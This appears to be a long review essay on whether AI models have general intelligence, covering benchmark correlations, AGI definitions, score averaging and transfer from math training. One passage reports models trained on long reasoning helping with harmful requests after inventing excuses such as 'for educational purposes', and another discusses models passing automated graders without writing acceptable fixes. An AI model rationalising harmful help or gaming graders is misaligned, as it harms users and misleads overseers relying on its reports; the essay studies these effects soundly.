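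The same thing happened with real models. Ilić and Gignac's tests included WinoGrande, the filtered successor to the Winograd schemas, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Scores on the two correlated at 0.69, yet the models averaged 74% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and only 18% on GSM8K. A model that did well on WinoGrande was likely to be better than most models at school mathematics, but could easily still get most of the problems wrong. Models have long since mastered GSM8K, but average scores on a newer, harder test can be just as low.

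Failures shared by every model don't affect the correlations between tasks. If every model scores zero on a task, there are no differences in score to correlate with other tasks. Researchers usually drop such tasks, along with those that every model gets right. A general factor could therefore account for nearly all the differences between models even if every model failed at whole sub-domains.

This is also true of *g*, but it causes less trouble with people because we already know a lot about what nearly everyone can do. A school that admits an olympiad medallist doesn't check whether the pupil can find the classroom, follow a conversation or remember what happened the day before. It assumes these abilities because the pupil is a person, and learns from the medal only that the pupil is probably cleverer than most.

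AI models don't always have the ordinary abilities that people share. Most people have scored nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles but do little better than chance on postgraduate science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. An employer who hires a person for doing well on a hard exam relies on both the correlation and these ordinary abilities. With a model, the employer has evidence of the correlation but has to check the ordinary abilities separately.

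The word "general" adds to the confusion, because someone who reads that researchers have found a general factor in language models could easily take it to mean that a model can do everything. Ilić and Gignac report a proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to use "artificial general intelligence" for the positive manifold rather than for a human level of ability. By that definition, the weak models of early 2024 could qualify as a group. Ilić and Gignac chose not to use the term, partly because their tests left out spatial ability.

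### The broken inference

TsviBT argues that people make a "broken inference" when they judge language models as they would judge each other. For example, a person who talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them, almost certainly has an intuition for the objects it describes. They can recognise the same structure somewhere new, or change a definition and sense what would follow. TsviBT thinks the same sentences from a language model don't imply that it has this intuition.

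The reason, in TsviBT's view, is that developers optimise the models for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well supplied with examples. Forming a new concept over months of work would be a better sign of understanding, but tasks like that are slow, hard to score and have few examples to learn from. They are also harder to talk about, so people notice the models' impressive sentences and overlook what the models haven't done.

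Suppose people and models with understanding would both produce the sentences 90% of the time. If only 1% of people without understanding could produce them, then by Bayes' rule, hearing them from a person multiplies the odds of understanding by 90. If 45% of models without understanding could, hearing them from a model only doubles the odds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a "broken" inference can still leave some evidence of understanding, and that the argument doesn't establish that models lack it.

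TsviBT adds that when a model performs impressively, people rightly conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they had thought. TsviBT thinks they should also conclude, but don't, that the task requires less general intelligence than they had thought, as happened with chess.

One reply is that models now succeed where there was no example to learn from. When a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, there was no earlier proof to train the model on. This is a strong objection to the idea, which TsviBT held vaguely in 2023, that a model's abilities are mostly "in the data". It is a weaker objection to the rest of the argument, because mathematicians can check a proof, and TsviBT includes tasks with checkable answers among those that developers optimise for.

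A stronger reply is that researchers can study many models to learn how well success on one task predicts success on another, so they don't need to rely on what holds for people. Zhu did this for four benchmarks meant to resemble professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. For each of the four, Zhu tried to predict models' scores from the other eleven benchmarks in the set. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models. Release timing and size alone accounted for only 46%, so the average carried a good deal of information beyond how new and large a model was.

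This supports making predictions from one benchmark to another, regardless of what the models understand. Whether it also supports predictions about work in general is less clear. The eleven benchmarks included the other three work-like ones, and Zhu grants that leaving out all four at once would have been a sharper test. Zhu also predicted how models compare with one another, so a model could come first on a benchmark, as predicted, and still fail most of its tasks. Since every benchmark has a scoring rule, none can show whether the prediction holds for work that nobody knows how to score.

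## Must a general system do everything, when people cannot?

No mathematician can do all of mathematics. An expert in number theory may not be able to follow a talk on fluid dynamics, and an excellent chef may never have made sushi. If a general system had to succeed at every task in a broad domain, no person would be generally intelligent.

People cannot do everything, which is a good objection to requiring full coverage of a domain. But the critic in the online exchange claimed only that being able to do everything in a general domain is sufficient for general capability. It evidently isn't necessary, since people manage with much less. The dessert cook, however, also covers less than everything, and nobody would call that cook generally competent. So we need a standard that most people meet and a specialist with large gaps does not.

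### What a typical adult can do

We could expect of an AI only what we expect of an ordinary educated person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition covers abilities that educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, so the number theorist's ignorance of fluid dynamics doesn't matter.

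Even so, the list is demanding. The sample questions ask about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of the Guardian Council in Iran and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Other parts of the test cover calculus and keeping a musical beat. Many educated adults can do some of these things, but few can do all of them.

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has a similar difficulty. It lists ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and plotting where the system falls among the people on each faculty. According to the paper, a system below the median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world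 work.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. But people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.5, as they would if each score were the sum of a shared part and a separate part that vary equally. If these parts are independent and follow the same bell curve, each measured from its average, a person is above the median on all ten when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all ten separate parts. Each of these eleven quantities is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

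By this standard, about ten adults in eleven have a significant weakness. The true share may be lower, because a score that combines several tests of one faculty would correlate more strongly with scores for other faculties than a single test does. Even so, most adults are clearly not typical at everything.

A lower mark works better. If the mark on each faculty were the level that 95% of adults reach, about three-quarters of people would pass on all ten. This is also closer to what employers take for granted in a new employee, who must be able to remember instructions but needn't be above average at it. A system could beat nearly everyone on seven faculties and still fail this test because of the other three.

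### What a person can learn

The chef who has never made sushi could learn to, which suggests judging generality by what someone can learn instead of what they can already do. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, based his definition of intelligence on learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His view is narrower than that of the many people who, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes, equate general intelligence with a broad set of abilities.

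Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns what it starts with, and the practice it gets, into skill at new tasks. Suppose two cooks roast a chicken equally well, but one learned in three attempts and the other in three hundred. The first seems to be the more intelligent learner, provided that cook had no head start, such as growing up in a restaurant kitchen, and can also roast chickens of other sizes in other ovens. The second condition matters because Chollet gives more credit for tasks that differ more from those in practice. On this view, an olympiad medal is hard to interpret because it is evidence of a skill but not of how much training the skill took.

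Judging generality by the ability to learn is a good answer to the objection that people cannot do everything, because failing at something one has never tried no longer counts as a gap. It also changes which gaps matter most in an AI, since continual learning, which Nesov thought was the missing piece, would be close to the whole of general intelligence rather than one ability among many.

But we would still have to ask how many kinds of task someone can learn, since a cook might learn any dessert in an afternoon and never learn to roast. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want researchers to measure AI by how fast it learns new tasks. They argue that a definition based on performance requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks, whereas speed of learning is a clear measure. Researchers would still have to choose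 which tasks to measure it on. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the choice to tasks with "utility" but don't define the word.

### Is human intelligence general at all?

Some researchers accept the objection's conclusion that people are not generally intelligent. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. People are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

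Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and so could in theory learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

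Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues reply to Hassabis in a paper. They write that Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever but is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. And even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, it has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

There are 2^100 black-and-white pictures on a ten-by-ten grid, and 2^(2^100) ways of sorting them into two piles. A person could learn only a tiny fraction of these ways, such as sorting by whether the pictures are mostly black or by whether they look like a letter. Nearly all the others are arbitrary lists of about 10^30 pictures, which nobody could memorise.

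Neither argument is convincing. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, so being one can't be what makes people generally intelligent. And our inability to learn arbitrary lists is hardly a limitation, because nobody has a use for them. "General" doesn't usually mean "universal". A general practitioner can't perform heart surgery, but can do something sensible about almost any common complaint and refers harder cases to specialists.

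Apart from the word itself, the two sides agree on a good deal. Hassabis accepts that people are somewhat specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can do or quickly learn a wide range of things. They disagree about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources favour specialists, and that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. They appeal to the *no free lunch theorem*, which implies that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But that average gives the arbitrary lists as much weight as the problems people care about. If useful problems have a lot in common, one method may do well on many of them. The language models that won olympiad gold were not specialised olympiad programs.

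Hassabis was also not making a claim about AI when he defended the brain. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he still thought existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

### General up to some level of difficulty

The example of the general practitioner suggests a more exact definition. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, addresses the worry that anyone with limited resources has to favour some tasks over others, which seems to make general intelligence impossible. The solution is to favour the *easy* tasks of every kind. A system is general if it succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is, and fails at harder ones.

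Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure this as follows:

1. Give every task a difficulty h, and let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system gets right.
2. The system's *capability* is the area under this curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.
3. Calculate a second area that gives more weight to success on hard tasks, M = ∫hψ(h) dh.
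4. The *spread* is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
5. *Generality* is 1/S.

If a system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails every harder one, M equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite.

Suppose the dishes range in difficulty from 0 to 10. Of the cooks who each scored 50 out of 100, the beginner makes every dish up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while the specialist makes half the dishes at every level. Both have a capability of 5. The beginner's M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25), or 0. The specialist's M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25), or 5, and the generality is 0.2.

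A weak system can therefore be more general than a strong one. In one example from the 2018 report, one agent has a capability of 3.78 and a generality of 0.22, while another has a capability of 7.45 and a generality of 0.09. An agent can also become more capable without becoming less general if its whole curve moves towards harder tasks.

The 2021 paper applied the measure to real results. On problems that ask for a letter in a series, one simple program had higher capability but lower generality than a human participant, because it could solve hard series that followed one kind of pattern but missed easy ones that didn't. People also varied a lot. When 496 of them tried 23 mazes, about 13% did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. On another test, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. This doesn't show that the programs had general intelligence,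 because the measure covers only the tasks in the test. If we tested the dessert cook only on desserts, that cook could have infinite generality too.

The measure also doesn't distinguish the specialist from the erratic cook, who gets any dish right half the time, because both have a flat curve at 50%. The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. If difficulty means how hard people find a task, a model that proves theorems but misclicks with a mouse passes hard tasks and fails easy ones, so it has low generality. If difficulty means how often AI models fail a task, the same model may look quite general, while people do hard tasks like making coffee with ease and struggle with easy ones like long multiplication.

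One advantage of the measure is that it makes generality a matter of degree. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 scheme from Google DeepMind, grades how well a system performs but sorts its breadth only into "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality.

### The argument that AI is already general

In early 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, they don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual has either. Their first tier of evidence is adequate conversation. The second is olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third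 is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and concluded that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current models.

A general system needn't do everything, but it still has to do enough. The article answers complaints about models largely one at a time. It answers the complaint that models have no body by noting that Stephen Hawking interacted almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and the complaint that they state falsehoods by noting that people have false memories. Each answer is reasonable by itself. An intelligent person can lack any one of several abilities, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent being could lack all of them. One good chef may be unable to roast and another unable to bake, but someone who can't roast, bake or make soup isn't a good chef.

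The second tier is also weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, because a model that wins a gold medal may still lack ordinary abilities that nearly everyone has.

The article drew several replies. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the article for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The switch matters if "general intelligence" means being able to do many kinds of things and "artificial general intelligence" means matching the range of things people can do.

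Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict text, and that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. Vannacci therefore thinks that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. This test seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain, people would fail it too, though they would be no less intelligent.

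In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks, even many of them, isn't sufficient evidence of it. They mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even new photographs, though nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. Some of their other evidence is out of date, but their point about benchmarks doesn't depend on it. For example, they wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but models can now do software work that would take a person about a week.

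The definition of AGI may settle whether current AI qualifies before anyone looks at the evidence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on learning or on human psychological tests. A single author did all the scoring and the evidence is now old, but the same ambiguity would affect newer models.

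### Averages that hide gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues rate a system on ten abilities and add the results into one "AGI score". Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. They took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century of factor analysis.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
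| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's page, though companies have since released much stronger ones. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model could not score higher on that part of the scale, whatever theorems it proved. The zero for long-term memory storage is the most serious gap, because they define such storage as the ability to keep learning new information.

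The total is an ordinary average, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths hide absences. Suppose system A scores 50 out of 100 on all ten abilities, and system B scores 100 on five and 0 on the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 500/10, or 50. To get the geometric mean, we multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root:

A: (50^10)^(1/10) = 50

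B: (100^5 × 0^5)^(1/10) = 0

Both means belong to a family with the formula

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the s's are the scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values punish weaknesses more, until only the worst score counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24, compared with arithmetic means of 27 and 58. (The 58 is a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

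Fourati is right that an arithmetic mean can hide a total absence, but the geometric mean exaggerates differences between scores near zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because it scores 0 on memory storage. Raising that score from 0 to 1 out of 100 would lift the geometric mean to 39, though hardly anyone would notice the improvement in practice. Raising it from 1 to 30 would be a big improvement, but would lift the mean only to 54. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the result would be 8.

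The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability falls from 70 to 19, because the model got zero on one part. Splitting the abilities further would probably reveal more zeros.

The geometric mean brings back the original objection. A deaf person scores zero on auditory processing. Their average could still be close to 90, but their geometric mean would be 0, the same as for something with no abilities at all.

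### When strengths can make up for gaps

Whether it is reasonable to average depends on how many abilities each job requires. Suppose that a score of 50 means succeeding half the time, and that a job requires several of the ten abilities, chosen at random, all of which have to work. Systems A and B would then complete these shares of the jobs:

| Abilities needed | A (50 on all ten) | B (100 on five, 0 on five) |
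|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0% |

If each job needs only one ability, the arithmetic mean is the right summary. B falls behind A as jobs need more abilities, which we would expect from Fourati's objection. But A also does badly, completing only one in a thousand of the jobs that need every ability. A reader could easily take its geometric mean of 50 to mean that it completes half of all jobs.

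The table's results also depend on nobody choosing jobs to suit the system. A manager who knows B's strengths can give it only jobs that need those five abilities, and it will complete every one, while A would still fail at least half of them. A restaurant can do the same with the dessert cook by hiring someone else for the main courses. In these cases strengths can make up for gaps, and a narrow system may be the better choice. But they don't make the system more general, just as more skill at desserts doesn't widen a cook's range. Burnell and colleagues avoid letting strengths offset gaps by reporting a profile of all ten faculties instead of a total.

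A gap also matters less when something else can replace the missing ability. A deaf person can often read instead of listening, and a model that stores no memories can keep notes in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately so that workarounds like these don't hide a gap. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Testing a system with its tools is more informative for someone deciding whether to use it, because a workaround that works is as good as the ability. But some workarounds replace only part of an ability. A forgetful cook can use notes to keep track of which customer has an allergy, but notes won't help much in learning to feel when a dough is ready.

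## Does skill trained on one kind of task carry over to others?

Calling mathematics a general domain in the method sense means predicting that what works in mathematics will work elsewhere. This prediction combines two separate claims. The first, *skill transfer*, is that training a model on mathematics also makes it better at other subjects. The second, *recipe transfer*, is that developers can repeat the same training procedure with data from another subject and get a model that is good at that subject.

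Skill transfer occurs when training on one kind of task improves performance on another, as if a pastry course made a cook better at roasting. In recipe transfer, the same training method works for the other task but has to be applied separately, so developers need data and a way of scoring attempts for every new subject.

Nesov forecast that similar training would soon produce models that solve many other technical problems. That forecast requires only recipe transfer, whereas concluding that the medal-winning model is itself good at other things requires skill transfer.

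### Game-playing systems

The game-playing systems of the 2010s showed that a training method can carry over to new games even when the learned skill doesn't. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, and other programs trained by reinforcement learning beat professionals at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. None of them became a general agent. DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for chess, Go and shogi but trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could only take in chess positions and put out chess moves, so it couldn't be used to play Go.

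Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), concludes from this that trained networks carry over badly to new tasks, but learning algorithms carry over very well. Its other example is the network design behind today's language models, which researchers developed for text but which also works for sounds and images.

Board games are an easy case, however. The program has the exact rules, can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, and always gets the result of each game. Transformer contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars, citing a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Developers of self-driving cars also used repeated practice and improvement, but it took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly a car can learn from each round of driving on real roads.

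Training language models on games can improve their performance on other tasks, perhaps because they reason in words. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The models improved on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, although this training included no mathematics. *SPIRAL* also found habits such as working through cases one by one and weighing outcomes by their probability in both the games and the models' mathematical solutions. But this transfer isn't reliable. *Stratagem* (2026), a later project of the same kind, found that ordinary self-play tends to teach tricks specific to one game, and adjusted the training to favour reasoning that applies elsewhere. The games may also have brought out an ability that was already there, because language models, unlike AlphaZero, have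 read a great deal of mathematics before they play their first game.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested skill transfer directly. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had finished pre-training but no post-training, and trained copies of it on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reward: it wrote its own solutions, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer. Another learned by imitation, which researchers call *supervised fine-tuning*: it practised reproducing a larger model's correct solutions word by word. These are some of their results, in percent:

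| Test | Before | After reward | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Postgraduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

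Both copies became much better at mathematics. The reward-trained copy also improved on every other test, while the imitation-trained copy got worse at programming, healthcare questions, conversation and following instructions.

Some of these changes, such as the rise in planning from 11% to over 65%, look too large for mathematical skill alone to explain. A model that has only been pre-trained often fails to give its answer in the form that the scoring program expects, and almost any further training can make this failure more or less common. A later experiment in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would give about 10%, the starting model scored 9%. After reward-based training in mathematics it scored 46%, and after imitating a larger model's solutions it scored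 1%. Because 1% is far worse than guessing, it is more likely that the scoring program could no longer find the model's answers than that the model had lost its knowledge.

Researchers had summed up results like these as "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes", where RL is reinforcement learning and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. Newer experiments suggest that the comparison was unfair to SFT because training stopped too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the weak result by training a model on 20,000 worked solutions for a single pass. When the model made eight passes instead, its scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended well above where they had started. Programming rose from 38% to 55% and postgraduate science from 44% to 63%.

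Hou and colleagues found another imbalance. The reward-trained model had made eight attempts at each problem, whereas the imitator was given one correct solution. When they gave the imitator about 138,000 solutions, as many as the reward-trained model had produced, the two did about equally well on twelve tests outside mathematics, even though about 98,000 of those solutions had the wrong final answer. The wrong solutions may still have contained useful steps. The best mixture of solutions beat reward-based training, but 90% of it came from a reward-trained model, so the imitator was partly copying the results of reward-based training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also suggests that poor training conditions, rather than imitation itself, may explain why imitation transfers poorly.

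Ren and colleagues also have the best evidence about *what* carries over. They trained a model on worked examples of Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The examples included all the false starts and corrections. The model's scores rose from 15% to 42% on AIME problems and from 44% to 53% on postgraduate science questions. Another copy was trained on far more mathematics, with varied problems but with the long reasoning removed from the solutions. It reached only 17% on the AIME problems and 48% on the science questions. The larger gains therefore seem to have come from learning habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end. Weaker models trained on long solutions tended to write longer answers without learning these habits.

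The models trained on long reasoning also became more likely to help with harmful requests, even though nothing in the mathematics problems had taught them to do so. They helped after reasoning their way to an excuse, such as "for educational purposes".

### Which subjects gain

How well a skill carries over also depends on the new task. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available reward-trained models with the models they came from, using 16 tests. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models were trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Training in either mathematics or programming improved scores in the other. Models trained on one or both gained 11 points in mathematics and 6 in programming, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests covering law, medicine, finance and checking facts against tables.

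To isolate the effect of the subject, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics got better at programming and worse at the knowledge tests. That decline is weak evidence that skill doesn't transfer, because the copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions also got worse at the knowledge tests, though it improved at mathematics. The training method didn't raise knowledge scores even when the training questions were about knowledge, at least for a model this small. The knowledge scores also have the same defect as MMLU-Pro. One of the 18 models scored 1% on a medical test whose only possible answers are yes, no and maybe, and the model it came from had scored 3%.

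These results are less encouraging than those of Huan and colleagues, possibly because the models had different starting points. The small model had already learned to imitate another model's long reasoning, so it may have had less to gain from the general habits such training teaches.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what code will do, and reading tables. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training came from another domain, but they hardly improved at the other three without training in that specific domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used a smaller and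 newer model, which again improved at mathematics after every kind of training and improved at logic and puzzles mainly after training on those tasks.

Zebra puzzles separate the two kinds of transfer especially well. The solver works out who lives in which house from clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house". Cheng and colleagues compared four models built from the same starting model. The three trained mainly on mathematics, or on science and mathematics together, scored 1% or less on the puzzles. The fourth, trained on all six domains including zebra puzzles, scored 39%. So reward-based training works for zebra puzzles, but training on mathematics taught the models almost nothing about solving them.

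Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pre-training. Models are pre-trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and science, so almost any later training can bring out abilities they already partly have. The paper cites work in which some models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. If this explanation is right, models improve at mathematics unusually easily, and we shouldn't expect an equal improvement in a subject that hardly appears in the pre-training data.

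The difficulty of the training problems also affects how well skill carries over. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly hard mathematics instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 16% to 22%, but its score on simple programming problems fell from 82% to 73%. A developer who trains a model only for harder contest problems may therefore get less carry-over to ordinary tasks.

Nearly all of these experiments used small open models, mostly Qwen models, which respond unusually well to this sort of training. Large companies rarely publish comparable experiments on their best models.

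### Answers that a program can check

Reward-based training suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. A model can even write new problems, keep those whose answers check out, and train on them. The method may depend on this automatic checking, which isn't possible for most other work, such as writing a novel. If so, rapid progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in general.

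In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel he was 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one basic doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery. Patel said this emphasis on verification suggested that Amodei did not believe the models generalise, since people get good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that generalisation was exactly why he was almost sure: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." In his pessimistic case, models would master all the tasks that can be checked and many, but not all, of the others.

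Patel also asked why companies build so many practice environments, such as simulated office software where a model learns to use a particular program. A model that could learn on the job wouldn't seem to need them. Amodei compared them to the early history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and didn't generalise well, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had set out to teach it, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Developers now want to make reward-based training equally broad, starting with contest mathematics, then adding programming and later many other tasks.

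If Amodei is right, general ability comes from broad training. An olympiad medal alone would then be weak evidence of general ability, because developers started with narrow training on contest mathematics.

Amodei gave no figures for how well skill carries over to unverifiable tasks, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered open-ended requests, and a *reward model*, a program trained on people's preferences, scored its replies. The conversation scores below are the percentage of comparisons in which a language model preferred the copy's reply to another model's.

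| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training improved conversation, as Amodei would expect. It produced 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this may only be the model learning to give an orderly reply, since it too had come straight from pre-training. Conversation training produced 93% of the gain from mathematics training on MATH500. It trailed mainly on the hardest problems, scoring 11.7% on the AIME against 14.3% for mathematics training.

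Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, still scored only 30% on AlpacaEval. This counts against the idea that training on a broad enough range of checkable tasks will also make a model good at other tasks, though the model had only four billion parameters and the result may not hold for one hundreds of times larger.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi mostly agreed with Amodei that training needs verification but the results often carry over to other tasks, though less well. Zvi added that people can verify more than they might think, because a task that seems uncheckable may have parts they can check. Checking the parts probably helps more with a mission to Mars, where engineers can test each component, than with a novel, where checking the dates and grammar doesn't show whether the book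 is interesting.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Even if someone could score every attempt, a model would still need material to practise on. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that no such material exists for most skills. Programming is an exception because the internet contains the work itself, millions of programs. For most other jobs, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. No public archive records, step by step, how people close an investment round or negotiate with an armed group.

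Reed expects these skills to come one at a time. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments and describes each one as a week of an engineer's work to fix a single observed failure. Reed thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now if training on some tasks produced skill at most others, and that Amodei's answer to Patel was only a loose analogy with GPT-2. The environments alone don't show whether skill carries over, because a company would build many of them whether it wanted to patch individual failures or give its models broad practice.

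Reed disputes the expectation that AI will first automate AI research and then, within months and mostly inside data centres, become better than people at everything. Reed argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples, and that simulation wouldn't help much because the system would need to know what success looks like in a job it doesn't yet understand. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. A model that improved itself against such tests would get better at passing them, but not necessarily at writing fixes that maintainers would accept. The essay takes its name from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Some of the information AI would need, such as what customers will prefer, also doesn't exist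 until somebody offers them a product. So Reed expects AI to acquire most skills slowly, through use in the real economy.

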